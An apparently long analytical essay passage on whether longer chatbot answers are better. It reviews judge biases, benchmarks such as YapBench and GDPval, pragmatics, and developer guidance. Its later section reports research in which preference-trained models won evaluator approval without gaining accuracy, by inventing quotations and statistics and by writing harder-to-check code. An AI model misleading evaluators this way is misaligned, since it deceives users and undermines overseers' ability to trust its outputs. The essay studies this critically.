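| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
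| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

From the first row to the last, length grows sixfold but entropy grows by only a quarter, so each added word brings less new information. The win rate peaked at about twice GPT-4's usual length, then fell even though entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. This is plausible but contradicts their definition of desirability as independent of length. They also don't establish how much weight desirability and entropy should each have, so their experiments show that both matter but don't show that quality is the sum of the two.

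### What people made of the same answers

Since GPT-4 wrote and judged all of these answers, the results could reflect its own preferences. The team therefore asked 25 tech workers who know language models well to vote on some of the answers. They judged the concise answers, the detailed answers, and a third set that GPT-4 wrote using a "Quality Enhancement" prompt, with instructions to be detailed, relevant and logical.

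The team also used the votes to test AdapAlpaca, its method of length control. AlpacaEval compares every answer with the same reference, regardless of length. AdapAlpaca has five references for each instruction, one from each row of the table above, and uses the one in the same length range as the answer under test.

| Answers | People, usual reference | GPT-4, usual reference | People, matched length | GPT-4, matched length |
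|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People also preferred the detailed answers, and they disliked the concise ones even more than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 overstated people's preference for detail by about four points, which is small next to the preference itself. This weakens the objection that only LLM judges prefer fuller answers. People also ranked the answers in the same order as ten public reward models, which Hu and colleagues found all scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. Hu and colleagues describe this as length bias, but since people agreed with the ranking, it doesn't show by itself that the reward models were wrong.

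When the references were of similar length, all three win rates from human votes moved about halfway back towards 50%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the longer references also containing more information. But a simple preference for length would produce the same change, because matching lengths removes the advantage in length as well as the one in information. The tripled and rambling answers could help decide between these explanations, but the table of human votes doesn't include them.

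The matching is also rough. References in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 60-word answer would still be compared with a reference more than twice its length. Matching hardly changed how often people preferred the concise answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Llama's won 5.7% of comparisons before matching and 7.2% after, while Qwen's won 9.2% before and 8.6% after. Either these answers had lost something important or the ranges are too wide.

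Hu and colleagues argue that AdapAlpaca is more reliable than AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which estimates statistically how an answer would have done against one of equal length. Because this estimate tries to correct for differences in length, it is fairer to compare it with people's votes at matched length than at unequal length. The gaps at matched length are about 6 points for the concise answers, 2 for the detailed ones and 10 for the Quality Enhancement set. For the concise answers, the gap is much larger at unequal length, where people gave them a win rate of 10.8%, against an estimate of 35.2%.

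### Does this apply to trained models?

Prompting a model for more detail differs from preference training, so the team also compared Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. Training made answers 39% to 45% longer. It raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points at the three model sizes, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points when AdapAlpaca matched the lengths. So 68% to 84% of the gain remained, a much larger share than in the WebGPT runs of the previous section.

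Part of this difference comes from the wide length ranges. The smallest Tülu model's average answer grew from 204 words to 283, both within the range of 200 to 400. Many answers from before and after training would have been compared with the same reference, so the longer ones could still benefit from their length.

In the length-only run by Singhal and colleagues, the policy beat the longest of eight samples on all three datasets, even though its answers were shorter on two of them, so training must have changed more than the word count. One possibility is that the answers contained more information, but the experiment didn't measure this.

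Prompting can have an even larger effect. Across six sets of instructions, the Quality Enhancement prompt raised the average win rates of four models by 16 to 23 points. This may be because the models knew more than they usually put in their answers, or because a single paragraph of prompting can easily sway an LLM judge. For GPT-4, the human votes support the first explanation.

### Information that nobody needed

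The main weakness of information mass is that it counts irrelevant facts as information. The entropy formula does not depend on what the person wanted to know. A digression may even add more entropy than another relevant sentence, because it takes the text in new directions.

Hu and colleagues count relevance as part of desirability, so their account relies on a judge that can detect useless extra material. GPT-4 did so when the details were plainly unrelated. It did worse on one of the team's own examples, which asked whether a tweet calling a woman an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, with general remarks on context, nuance and respectful discussion, while people chose a much shorter one. Those remarks were on topic, but the user had asked for a decision.

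The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict with *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which found that people slightly preferred answers with less of the exaggerated features. Its rewrites inflated existing answers, while Hu and colleagues' prompt asked for wider coverage. Both results make sense if people like added content but dislike added wording.

### How professionals judge finished work

Professionals should be better at noticing useless material in their own field, at least if they have time to read. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with products such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. For an open subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work from AI models and human professionals. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so a hurried impression of thoroughness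 is unlikely to explain the results.

The experts often considered structure, style and aesthetics as well as correctness. They also wrote down their reasons, and the 2026 version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues sorts the failures they named. These are some of the categories, as percentages of all samples:

| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
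| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Required content missing | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

For every model, experts complained about missing content more often than about factual errors, which supports the argument that leaving things out makes answers worse. But the tasks required this content, and experts considered 89% of the tasks well specified, so the table doesn't show that experts wanted unrequested extras. The table also has no category for excess material, so complaints about it may have gone uncounted.

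Broken formatting also differs from plain formatting. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, for example. A comparison of two models gives better evidence that experts reward good presentation. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions. Claude had the best overall result, with work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

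The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives win rates by file type. On plain text, GPT-5 won 22% of comparisons and Claude won 14%, but Claude was ahead of GPT-5 on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides, winning 45% to 48%. Different file types involve different tasks, so the rise in Claude's win rate doesn't isolate the effect of layout. The reversal between the two models is better evidence of that effect, though Claude's file-creation tool may have helped it in other ways.

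OpenAI's team also wrote a prompt to fix GPT-5's weaknesses, which raised its win rate by five points. The instructions were to inspect every page as an image, be comprehensive without extra verbosity, and limit the message accompanying the files to four sentences. The prompt made these changes all at once, so the gain can't be credited to brevity. Still, it called for a thorough document and a brief chat message, while a long chat answer has to serve as both.

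Even careful experts often disagreed: their agreement was 71% on the paper's measure. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings. Some of the weight experts gave to presentation may therefore be personal taste.

Later versions of GDPval are weaker evidence of what experts prefer. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis reruns the benchmark's tasks, but that its first edition used an LLM judge. OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, with 22% fewer output tokens. Those tokens may include hidden reasoning, so the finished documents may not have been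 shorter.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that grades presentation separately from correctness and analysis, partly to catch work that looks polished but is wrong. Claude Fable 5 was one of the two best models for presentation and had the highest pass rate on correctness, but it met every correctness criterion on only 3% of tasks. An expert who gives a single overall verdict, as in GDPval, has to weigh polish against errors.

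### Steps that help the model

Length can also make an answer more accurate. A language model writes one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. Suppose someone asks for the price of 17 tickets at £23 each with a 15% discount. If the answer starts with the total, the model must multiply, take the percentage and subtract before writing anything. If it first writes that the tickets cost £391 and the discount is £58.65, it can use both figures to reach £332.35. The written steps give the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results, so a training method that cut them to save words could make it less accurate.

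This argument justifies only the text before the conclusion. Steps, tips and suggestions written after it may help the reader understand the answer, but they can't have helped the model find it.

The argument that models need working space was stronger for models like the Llama-7B policies of 2023, which could only work through a problem in the answer itself. Newer reasoning models can do this before they begin the answer, in separate text that the chat interface hides or summarises. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* counts these reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens. In the original GDPval tests, more reasoning effort improved results by up to 4.3 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and 6.1 for GPT-5. Extra computation still helps, but a model can now show the user only the result. The need for working space therefore no longer justifies a long visible answer, except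 when a model runs without hidden reasoning.

More reasoning or answer text does not guarantee better work. On AA-Briefcase, Gemini 3.5 Flash used about 146,000 reasoning and answer tokens per task, slightly more than Claude Fable 5's 139,000, but scored far lower.

Visible steps can still help a reader check the answer. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* uses rubrics from 182 finance and law professionals, and one rubric category covers whether a reader can follow and audit the reasoning. Models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which Scale AI considers a serious weakness in professional use. An LLM judge applied the rubrics, but its agreement with experts (80.2%) was about as high as that between two experts (79.6%). Even with these rubrics, longer answers didn't always score higher. On finance tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking did about as well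 as Claude 4.5 Sonnet with substantially shorter answers.

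## The case that it depends on what the user wanted

An accountant who has to sign off a calculation wants to see every step, but a colleague who needs the total for a meeting in two minutes doesn't. Both may type the same question, and some people argue that nobody can call a long answer better or worse without knowing which of them asked. Prompts rarely contain that information, so reward models, LLM judges and paid annotators all have to guess the user's implicit intent, which is what the user wants from an answer but has not written in the prompt.

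If this is right, some of the conflicting results may come from judges who pictured different readers. It would also mean that a model fails when it gives every question a long, formatted answer, even if each answer would have suited some reader.

### What a purpose requires

The idea that the right amount of information depends on a purpose is much older than chat models. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each remark to suit their shared purpose at that moment. His two maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the current purpose requires, and no more informative than that. He compares this to mending a car. Someone who needs four screws at some stage of the repair expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

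Grice was unsure about the second maxim. He thought that saying too much might only waste time, and that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", might already rule out the excess. But he also noted that surplus information can raise side issues and can mislead listeners who assume the speaker had a reason to include it. In another of his examples, a man who is asked how a friend is getting on at a bank replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark is true, but the listener will wonder what prompted it. Chat answers can mislead in the same way. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg and also gets a paragraph about salmonella may conclude that something is wrong with their eggs.

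In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) argue, without relying on Grice's maxims, that people look for relevance because their attention is limited. In their account, information is more relevant to a person the more worthwhile conclusions it leads to, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process.

They illustrate this with Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and rings her host to ask what is for dinner. He could truthfully tell her that dinner is meat, that it is chicken, or that either it is chicken or $7^2 - 3$ is not 46. "Chicken" is more relevant to her than "meat" because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than the version with the arithmetic, which is logically equivalent but takes more work to understand. The extra detail matters so much because of her allergy, and a guest who eats everything would gain much less from it.

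The five-fact example has the same structure, with a value for each fact and a deduction for the effort of reading it. Wilson and Sperber would probably object to the numbers, because they describe relevance as comparative rather than quantitative. They consider factors such as the strength of a conclusion or a person's level of attention unlikely to be measurable on a numerical scale. The example can show how the best length depends on the reader, but nobody could measure these values in a real person.

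### The same facts for different readers

So far the usual reader in the example has spent 1.5 of effort on each fact. Here are the net values if only that number changes:

| Facts in the answer | Effort of 0.75 per fact | Effort of 1.5 per fact | Effort of 3 per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.25 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 9.0 | **6.0** |
| 3 | 11.75 | **9.5** | 5.0 |
| 4 | **12.0** | 9.0 | 3.0 |
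| 5 | 11.75 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

The patient reader on the left should get four facts, and the hurried reader on the right should get two. An answer with five facts is nearly ideal for the patient reader but almost worthless to the hurried one, who would have been better off with just one.

The table assumes that people read the whole answer. The most valuable facts come first, so a hurried reader who stopped after two would still get the full 6.0, and the other three facts would do no harm. But a reader who hasn't read the rest of an answer can't easily know that it is safe to skip.

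A different purpose can also change how useful each fact is. A reader who already knows the first fact might want only the second and third. An answer with the first two facts would then be the right length, but it would repeat a fact the reader knows and omit one they want.

### Giving the judges a purpose

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested the effect of telling judges more about the person asking. They sampled 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test chat models. GPT-4o classified 76% of them as open-ended, meaning they allow many different detailed answers, and 18% as missing essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?" Three language models then assessed whether each prompt needed more context to be answered well. All three classified 1,881 prompts, just over half, as needing it.

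For each of these prompts, a language model wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. It might follow "Is coffee good for you?" by asking whether the user has high blood pressure. Other questions covered the user's expertise or the detail, format and length they wanted. The team kept only questions that all three models rated as important. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each, so that the answers together described a consistent user. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

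The team compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the ordinary condition, nobody saw the added context. In another, the models answered the bare prompt but the judges saw the context. In the last, both the models and the judges saw it. Three people judged each of 100 examples per pair and condition, and five LLM judges also compared each pair. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won, with ties making up the rest:

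| Models | Judges | No context | Judges see context | Models and judges see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| | LLM judges | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| | LLM judges | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
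| | LLM judges | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

Malaviya and colleagues emphasise that context can reverse rankings, but people and LLM judges differ in when this happens. When evaluators saw the context but the models had answered without it, LLM judges reversed two rankings and turned a near-tie into a clear win for Llama. People reversed none, although Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9. People reversed two rankings only when the models also saw the context and could adapt their answers. The human results therefore show mainly that some models were better at using information about the user. They give less reason to think that people had misjudged the original answers, though a sample of 100 examples per pair could easily miss a moderate change.

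Context also increased agreement among judges, measured as the average share who sided with the majority. Agreement rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points for people and about 3 to 11 points for LLM judges. All six increases for LLM judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six for people was.

The human figures, between 66% and 76%, also overstate how much people agreed. Three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would average 75% on this measure, or 63% if a tie were as likely as either answer. Even with context, people's agreement was not far from chance, but it reached 77% to 83% when one answer met more of the user's stated requirements than the other. A stated purpose seems to help people agree, provided that the two answers differ in how well they serve it.

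Judges who saw the context were also 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to justify their choice by surface features such as style, formatting or length. However, the people who saw the context had to check every requirement before giving an overall verdict, and that alone could have turned their attention to content.

In the same paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default answers, written without information about the user, as more suitable for people with a basic understanding of a topic than for experts. When the team told GPT-4o what kind of user it was answering, its performance was particularly uneven for length and level of detail, and its answers were often too simple or too wordy. So stating one's intent did not guarantee a suitable answer, at least from a 2024 model. Both results rest on one language model's ratings of another. The team compared some ratings of default answers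 with people's ratings, but for age, culture and income, not for expertise.

All the context in these experiments was invented, and nobody asked the people who wrote the original prompts what they wanted. The results therefore show how much verdicts depend on an assumed purpose, but they don't show which purposes are common.

### When a short answer is enough

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the guesswork by choosing prompts for which they expect almost everyone to want a short answer. Of the 304 prompts in their benchmark, YapBench, 126 are factual questions, such as "Who wrote 1984?", and 118 are requests for a single command or line of code. The other 60 are prompts with almost no content, such as "help", a row of emoticons or the number 42.

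For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest answer that it considered correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. For unclear prompts this is usually a request for clarification. If $B$ is the length of this baseline in characters and $L$ the length of a model's answer, the excess is

$$\max(0,\; L - B)$$

Markdown symbols don't count towards the length. The overall score is the average of a model's median excess in the three categories. An excess of a few dozen characters is hardly a fault. "George Orwell" has 13 characters, and "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so answering in a full sentence already adds 12.

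The leaderboard has 76 entries, with models released up to December 2025. A selection shows how much they vary:

| Model | Overall excess | Unclear prompts | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
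| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.0 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427.0 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, wrote the least unnecessary text of any model. Newer models tend to write slightly more of it, but the correlation with release date is only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. The large difference between GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, two models in the same family, suggests that developers can change this behaviour considerably.

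Models that look similar overall also differ by category. GPT-5 added almost nothing to factual answers but a median of 272.5 characters to its replies to unclear prompts. GPT-4o gave short replies to unclear prompts but long explanations around single lines of code. These differences make it harder to attribute all the extra text to a general habit of writing at length.

The view that a longer answer's value depends on what the user wanted is easiest to defend when the prompt is unclear. Given only the prompt "42", Gemini 3 Flash mentioned Douglas Adams's novel, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, the baseball player Jackie Robinson, Spider-Man and the computer code for an asterisk, and then asked whether the user had a question in mind. Olmo 3.1 32B Think answered the prompt "1" by asking how it could help. Reading through every possible meaning takes far more effort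 than reading a short question, and all but one of the meanings are likely to be useless.

YapBench's formula never penalizes an answer for being too short, and Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct, so a model that replied "OK" to everything would top the leaderboard. In Grice's terms, the benchmark measures whether models say more than the purpose requires but not whether they say enough. The team plans to add prompts that call for detail as a control.

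The team's baselines also depend on its own idea of a typical user. When asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation, not heat, defines a desert. Many people expect the Sahara and might take "Antarctica" alone for a mistake, so the explanation is probably worth reading. The response then ranked the three largest deserts, which is harder to justify.

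### What developers aim for

Developers have to choose a default length for people whose intent they can't see, and some have published guidance on how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's guidance, the Model Spec, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" and another of asking clarifying questions when necessary, according to OpenAI's summary in *Introducing the Model Spec*. OpenAI has since revised the document, so this wording may no longer stand. An update on August 18, 2026 removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning, among other changes, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

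According to OpenAI's overview, most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override. Each of these defaults is a guess about what people want, and the model should abandon it once someone states a preference.

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal a response. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want changes to its content. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and the standards the user would take for granted, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

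OpenAI's early rule was to balance two qualities, while Anthropic's document focuses on working out what the person wants. This difference probably has little effect on the length of answers, because nobody can tell whether an answer is efficient without some idea of what it is for.

Anthropic's examples also show that a user's intent can justify either more text or less. If Claude is fixing one bug and notices another, it should point out the second, because the user probably wants the whole program to work. But someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to be taught how to write it. A model could defend almost any addition by claiming it serves the user's deeper goals, and Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

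Both companies present these documents as aims. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well models follow it. A test of a rule like "thorough but efficient" still has the original difficulty, because the grader also has to decide how much the user needed.

### Settings, requests and questions

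Developers can also let users state their preference in advance through a verbosity setting, which makes a model's answers shorter or longer by default. This turns one part of implicit intent into an explicit instruction. The methods section of the YapBench paper mentions models with such settings, but the leaderboard has no separate rows for them. It does have separate rows for reasoning modes, which often made little difference to the visible answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had an overall excess of 86.8 characters without reasoning and 89.8 with it.

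A single setting works poorly because the same person wants different amounts of text at different times. The hurried reader in the five-fact example should get two facts. But if another question had six relevant facts worth 5 each, that reader would want all six, for a net value of 12 instead of the 4 they would get from two. A fixed limit of two facts would suit the first question but make the second answer far too short. A more useful setting would specify how much a fact has to be worth before the reader wants to see it, and let the length vary. Even then, the model has to judge what each fact is worth to that reader.

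Requests for a shorter or longer version would also be evidence of what users wanted, because they come from the person who asked the original question. But someone who gets too much information can skim the answer and leave, so they are less likely to ask for a change than someone who gets too little. If a chat service received as many requests for shorter answers as for longer ones, its answers would probably be too long more often than too short. A request for more also doesn't always mean that the first answer was inadequate, since some people may prefer to start with a summary and then choose what to read about in detail.

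Finally, the model can ask what the user wants before it answers. This also takes the user's time, so it is worthwhile only if the reply is likely to improve the answer enough. How much the answer has to improve and which default to choose both depend on how varied the users are.

### Judging a default by its users

Some user will want a seven-paragraph answer, so if one possible reader is enough to justify a length, appealing to intent rules out no length. A developer could then defend any effect of training by describing a user who would have liked it. Grice allowed that the purpose of a conversation may be very vague, but he didn't go this far, and insisted that some contributions would be unsuitable at every stage.

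The better reply is that a default has to serve everyone who sends a given prompt, so we should judge it by how well it serves the actual mix of those people. Suppose half the readers in the five-fact example are patient (effort of 0.75 per fact) and half are hurried (effort of 3 per fact). The average net value is 8.25 for two facts, about 8.4 for three, 7.5 for four and about 6.1 for five. The best default is therefore three facts, although neither kind of reader would have chosen three.

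The best default depends on the mix of readers. Four facts are best on average if fewer than one reader in nine is hurried, and two are best if more than five in nine are. Five facts are never the best default for any mix of these two groups. Some exceptionally patient readers may want the fifth fact, but five would be the best default only if such readers were common enough to bring the average effort below 0.5.

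With the same numbers, a model that knew which kind of reader it had could give each the best answer, raising the average net value from about 8.4 to 9.0. A clarifying question is therefore worthwhile only if it takes the reader less than about 0.6 of effort, which is less than even the patient reader needs for one fact. So it is probably better just to answer. A prompt like "42" is different because any particular guess is likely to be wrong, and a good answer to the wrong question has very little value.

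Win rates are a poor way to find the best default, even if the judges are a perfect sample of the users. Suppose 60% of readers are patient and 40% are hurried. In a vote between three facts and four, the patient majority prefers four, so the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons. But each patient reader gains only 0.25 from the fourth fact, while each hurried reader loses 2, and the average net value falls from 9.05 to 8.4. A reward model trained on these votes would score the longer answer higher. The comparisons record which answer each person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. (Averaging also involves a choice, since it treats a loss to one reader as equal to the same gain for another.)

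Evaluators can apply this standard to real answers, at least roughly, because a prompt often contains some evidence about who wrote it. Wang and colleagues defended the long answer to the request for a folk tune in ABC notation by suggesting that the extra material would help beginners. The tips for composing may help them. But people who ask for ABC notation by name probably already know what it is, so the introduction to the notation would help few of them.

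## Whose judgment defines a better answer

A developer who knew exactly who sends each prompt would still need a way to tell whether the answers helped those people. Most of the evidence so far comes from asking a person or an LLM judge which of two answers is better. Other standards are possible, and the dispute about long answers is partly about which one to use.

A quick vote is the choice someone makes after seeing two answers side by side, usually without checking either. A considered judgment is the verdict the same person, or an expert, reaches after taking the time to check the facts. The outcome is what happens to the user afterwards, such as whether they decide correctly, whether they finish the task and how long it takes.

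Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease and asks how much notice they must give. A short answer gives the correct period, two months, and cites the clause. A long answer has headings, a summary of the lease, a template letter and tips on recovering the deposit, but it gives the period as one month, based on a misreading of the clause. Many people would vote for the long answer because it offers more and nothing in it looks wrong. Anyone who checked the lease would choose the short one instead, and a tenant who acted on the long answer without checking could owe an extra month's rent.

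An answer can also win both the vote and a careful review yet leave the user worse off. Suppose instead that both answers are correct and that the tenant's notice must arrive today. The short answer gives this deadline in its second sentence, and the long one gives it in its sixth paragraph. A lawyer who reads both carefully may prefer the long answer because it is more complete, but a tenant who skims it may miss the deadline.

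Most human win rates in this debate are closer to quick votes than to considered judgments. The main exception is GDPval, whose experts spent more than an hour on each comparison. Votes on public comparison sites are probably the quickest. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes these voters as untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a comparison. At 240 words a minute, two 500-word answers take over four minutes to read, so a voter who spends one minute can read at most a quarter of the text.

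### Approval under a time limit

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training can raise people's approval of answers without making the answers more correct. They used tasks with known right answers so they could compare approval with correctness. The models are small and old by current standards, but the experiment remains one of the most direct attempts to measure this gap with human evaluators.

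In the first task, a model read a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. In the second task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests, an average of 34 per problem.

The team trained Llama-2-7B on the questions in two separate runs, one with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a task-specific reward model trained on people's assessments of similar arguments. For programming, the team trained Deepseek-Coder-7B to pass only the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

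The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading tasks and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes per question, with the passage available, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced each output.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
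|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness hardly changed. Less effort doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people don't account for the result.

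Wen and colleagues didn't study length itself, but some of the misleading material resembles the extra content in long chat answers. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with a general argument; after training, it defended the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the statistics persuaded an evaluator. The additions were on topic and looked like evidence, so a hurried reader had little reason to discount them.

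The programs show that evaluators can approve an answer for reasons other than polish. Training made incorrect programs harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, and evaluators fell back on running a few simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, but its clear layout made its mistake easy to find.

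### How ordinary was the training?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind these results and disputed that the training was typical in their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question task, the code cut each passage so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but had no way to check whether it was true.

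A model can hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions. Chandna and colleagues report that the original model chose the correct answer about 52% of the time before training with the general reward and about 50% afterwards, which is the rate expected from guessing. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they went back to the short passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original decline in correctness didn't return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to improve, while the rest of the original pattern may depend on the older model or other details of the set-up.

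The criticism is limited because the three critics repeated only the run with the general reward model, not the human evaluation. The programming result has a milder version of the same problem, because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code. Wen's team told the critics that they restricted the information deliberately, since human judges in earlier work also hadn't read the whole story, but their paper doesn't mention the restriction.

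This criticism weakens the claim about training more than it weakens the human measurements. Paid and experienced people, with the passage in front of them, approved 70% of one model's wrong answers within three minutes. This is good evidence that timed judgments can be very inaccurate when false answers are well argued, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training, in which the models have access to the information they need, produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues themselves consider the risk plausible.

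### Longer explanations and the reader's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The participants, recruited online, mostly lacked expertise in the subjects.

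In the main experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Each explanation took one of nine forms, combining three levels of expressed certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. The team gave the models no length instruction for the long explanations, so these were the models' default length, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. The short explanations had medians of 24 to 34 words. The briefest form gave only the answer and the degree of certainty, in about 9 words.

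People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without a real difference, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short against none. Both differences are therefore very probably real, but Bayes factors don't measure how large they are.

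The team fixed each answer before the model wrote the explanation, so length could not have made the answers more accurate, but it could have helped readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The team calculated the probability that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. Readers averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

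This is the clearest evidence that length can win trust without earning it. It doesn't follow that the extra trust made people worse off. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers are correct, and a longer explanation makes people accept both correct and incorrect answers more often, by the same amount. Let $C$ be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and $K$ the cost of rejecting a right one. The longer explanation then helps on average if

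$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{K}$$

If 55% of answers are correct, as with GPT-3.5 on these questions, the extra trust does harm once accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. If 95% are correct, accepting a wrong answer has to be 19 times as bad. Being more trusting may therefore be a good policy for everyday questions to an accurate model, but probably not for questions about a drug dose or a contract.

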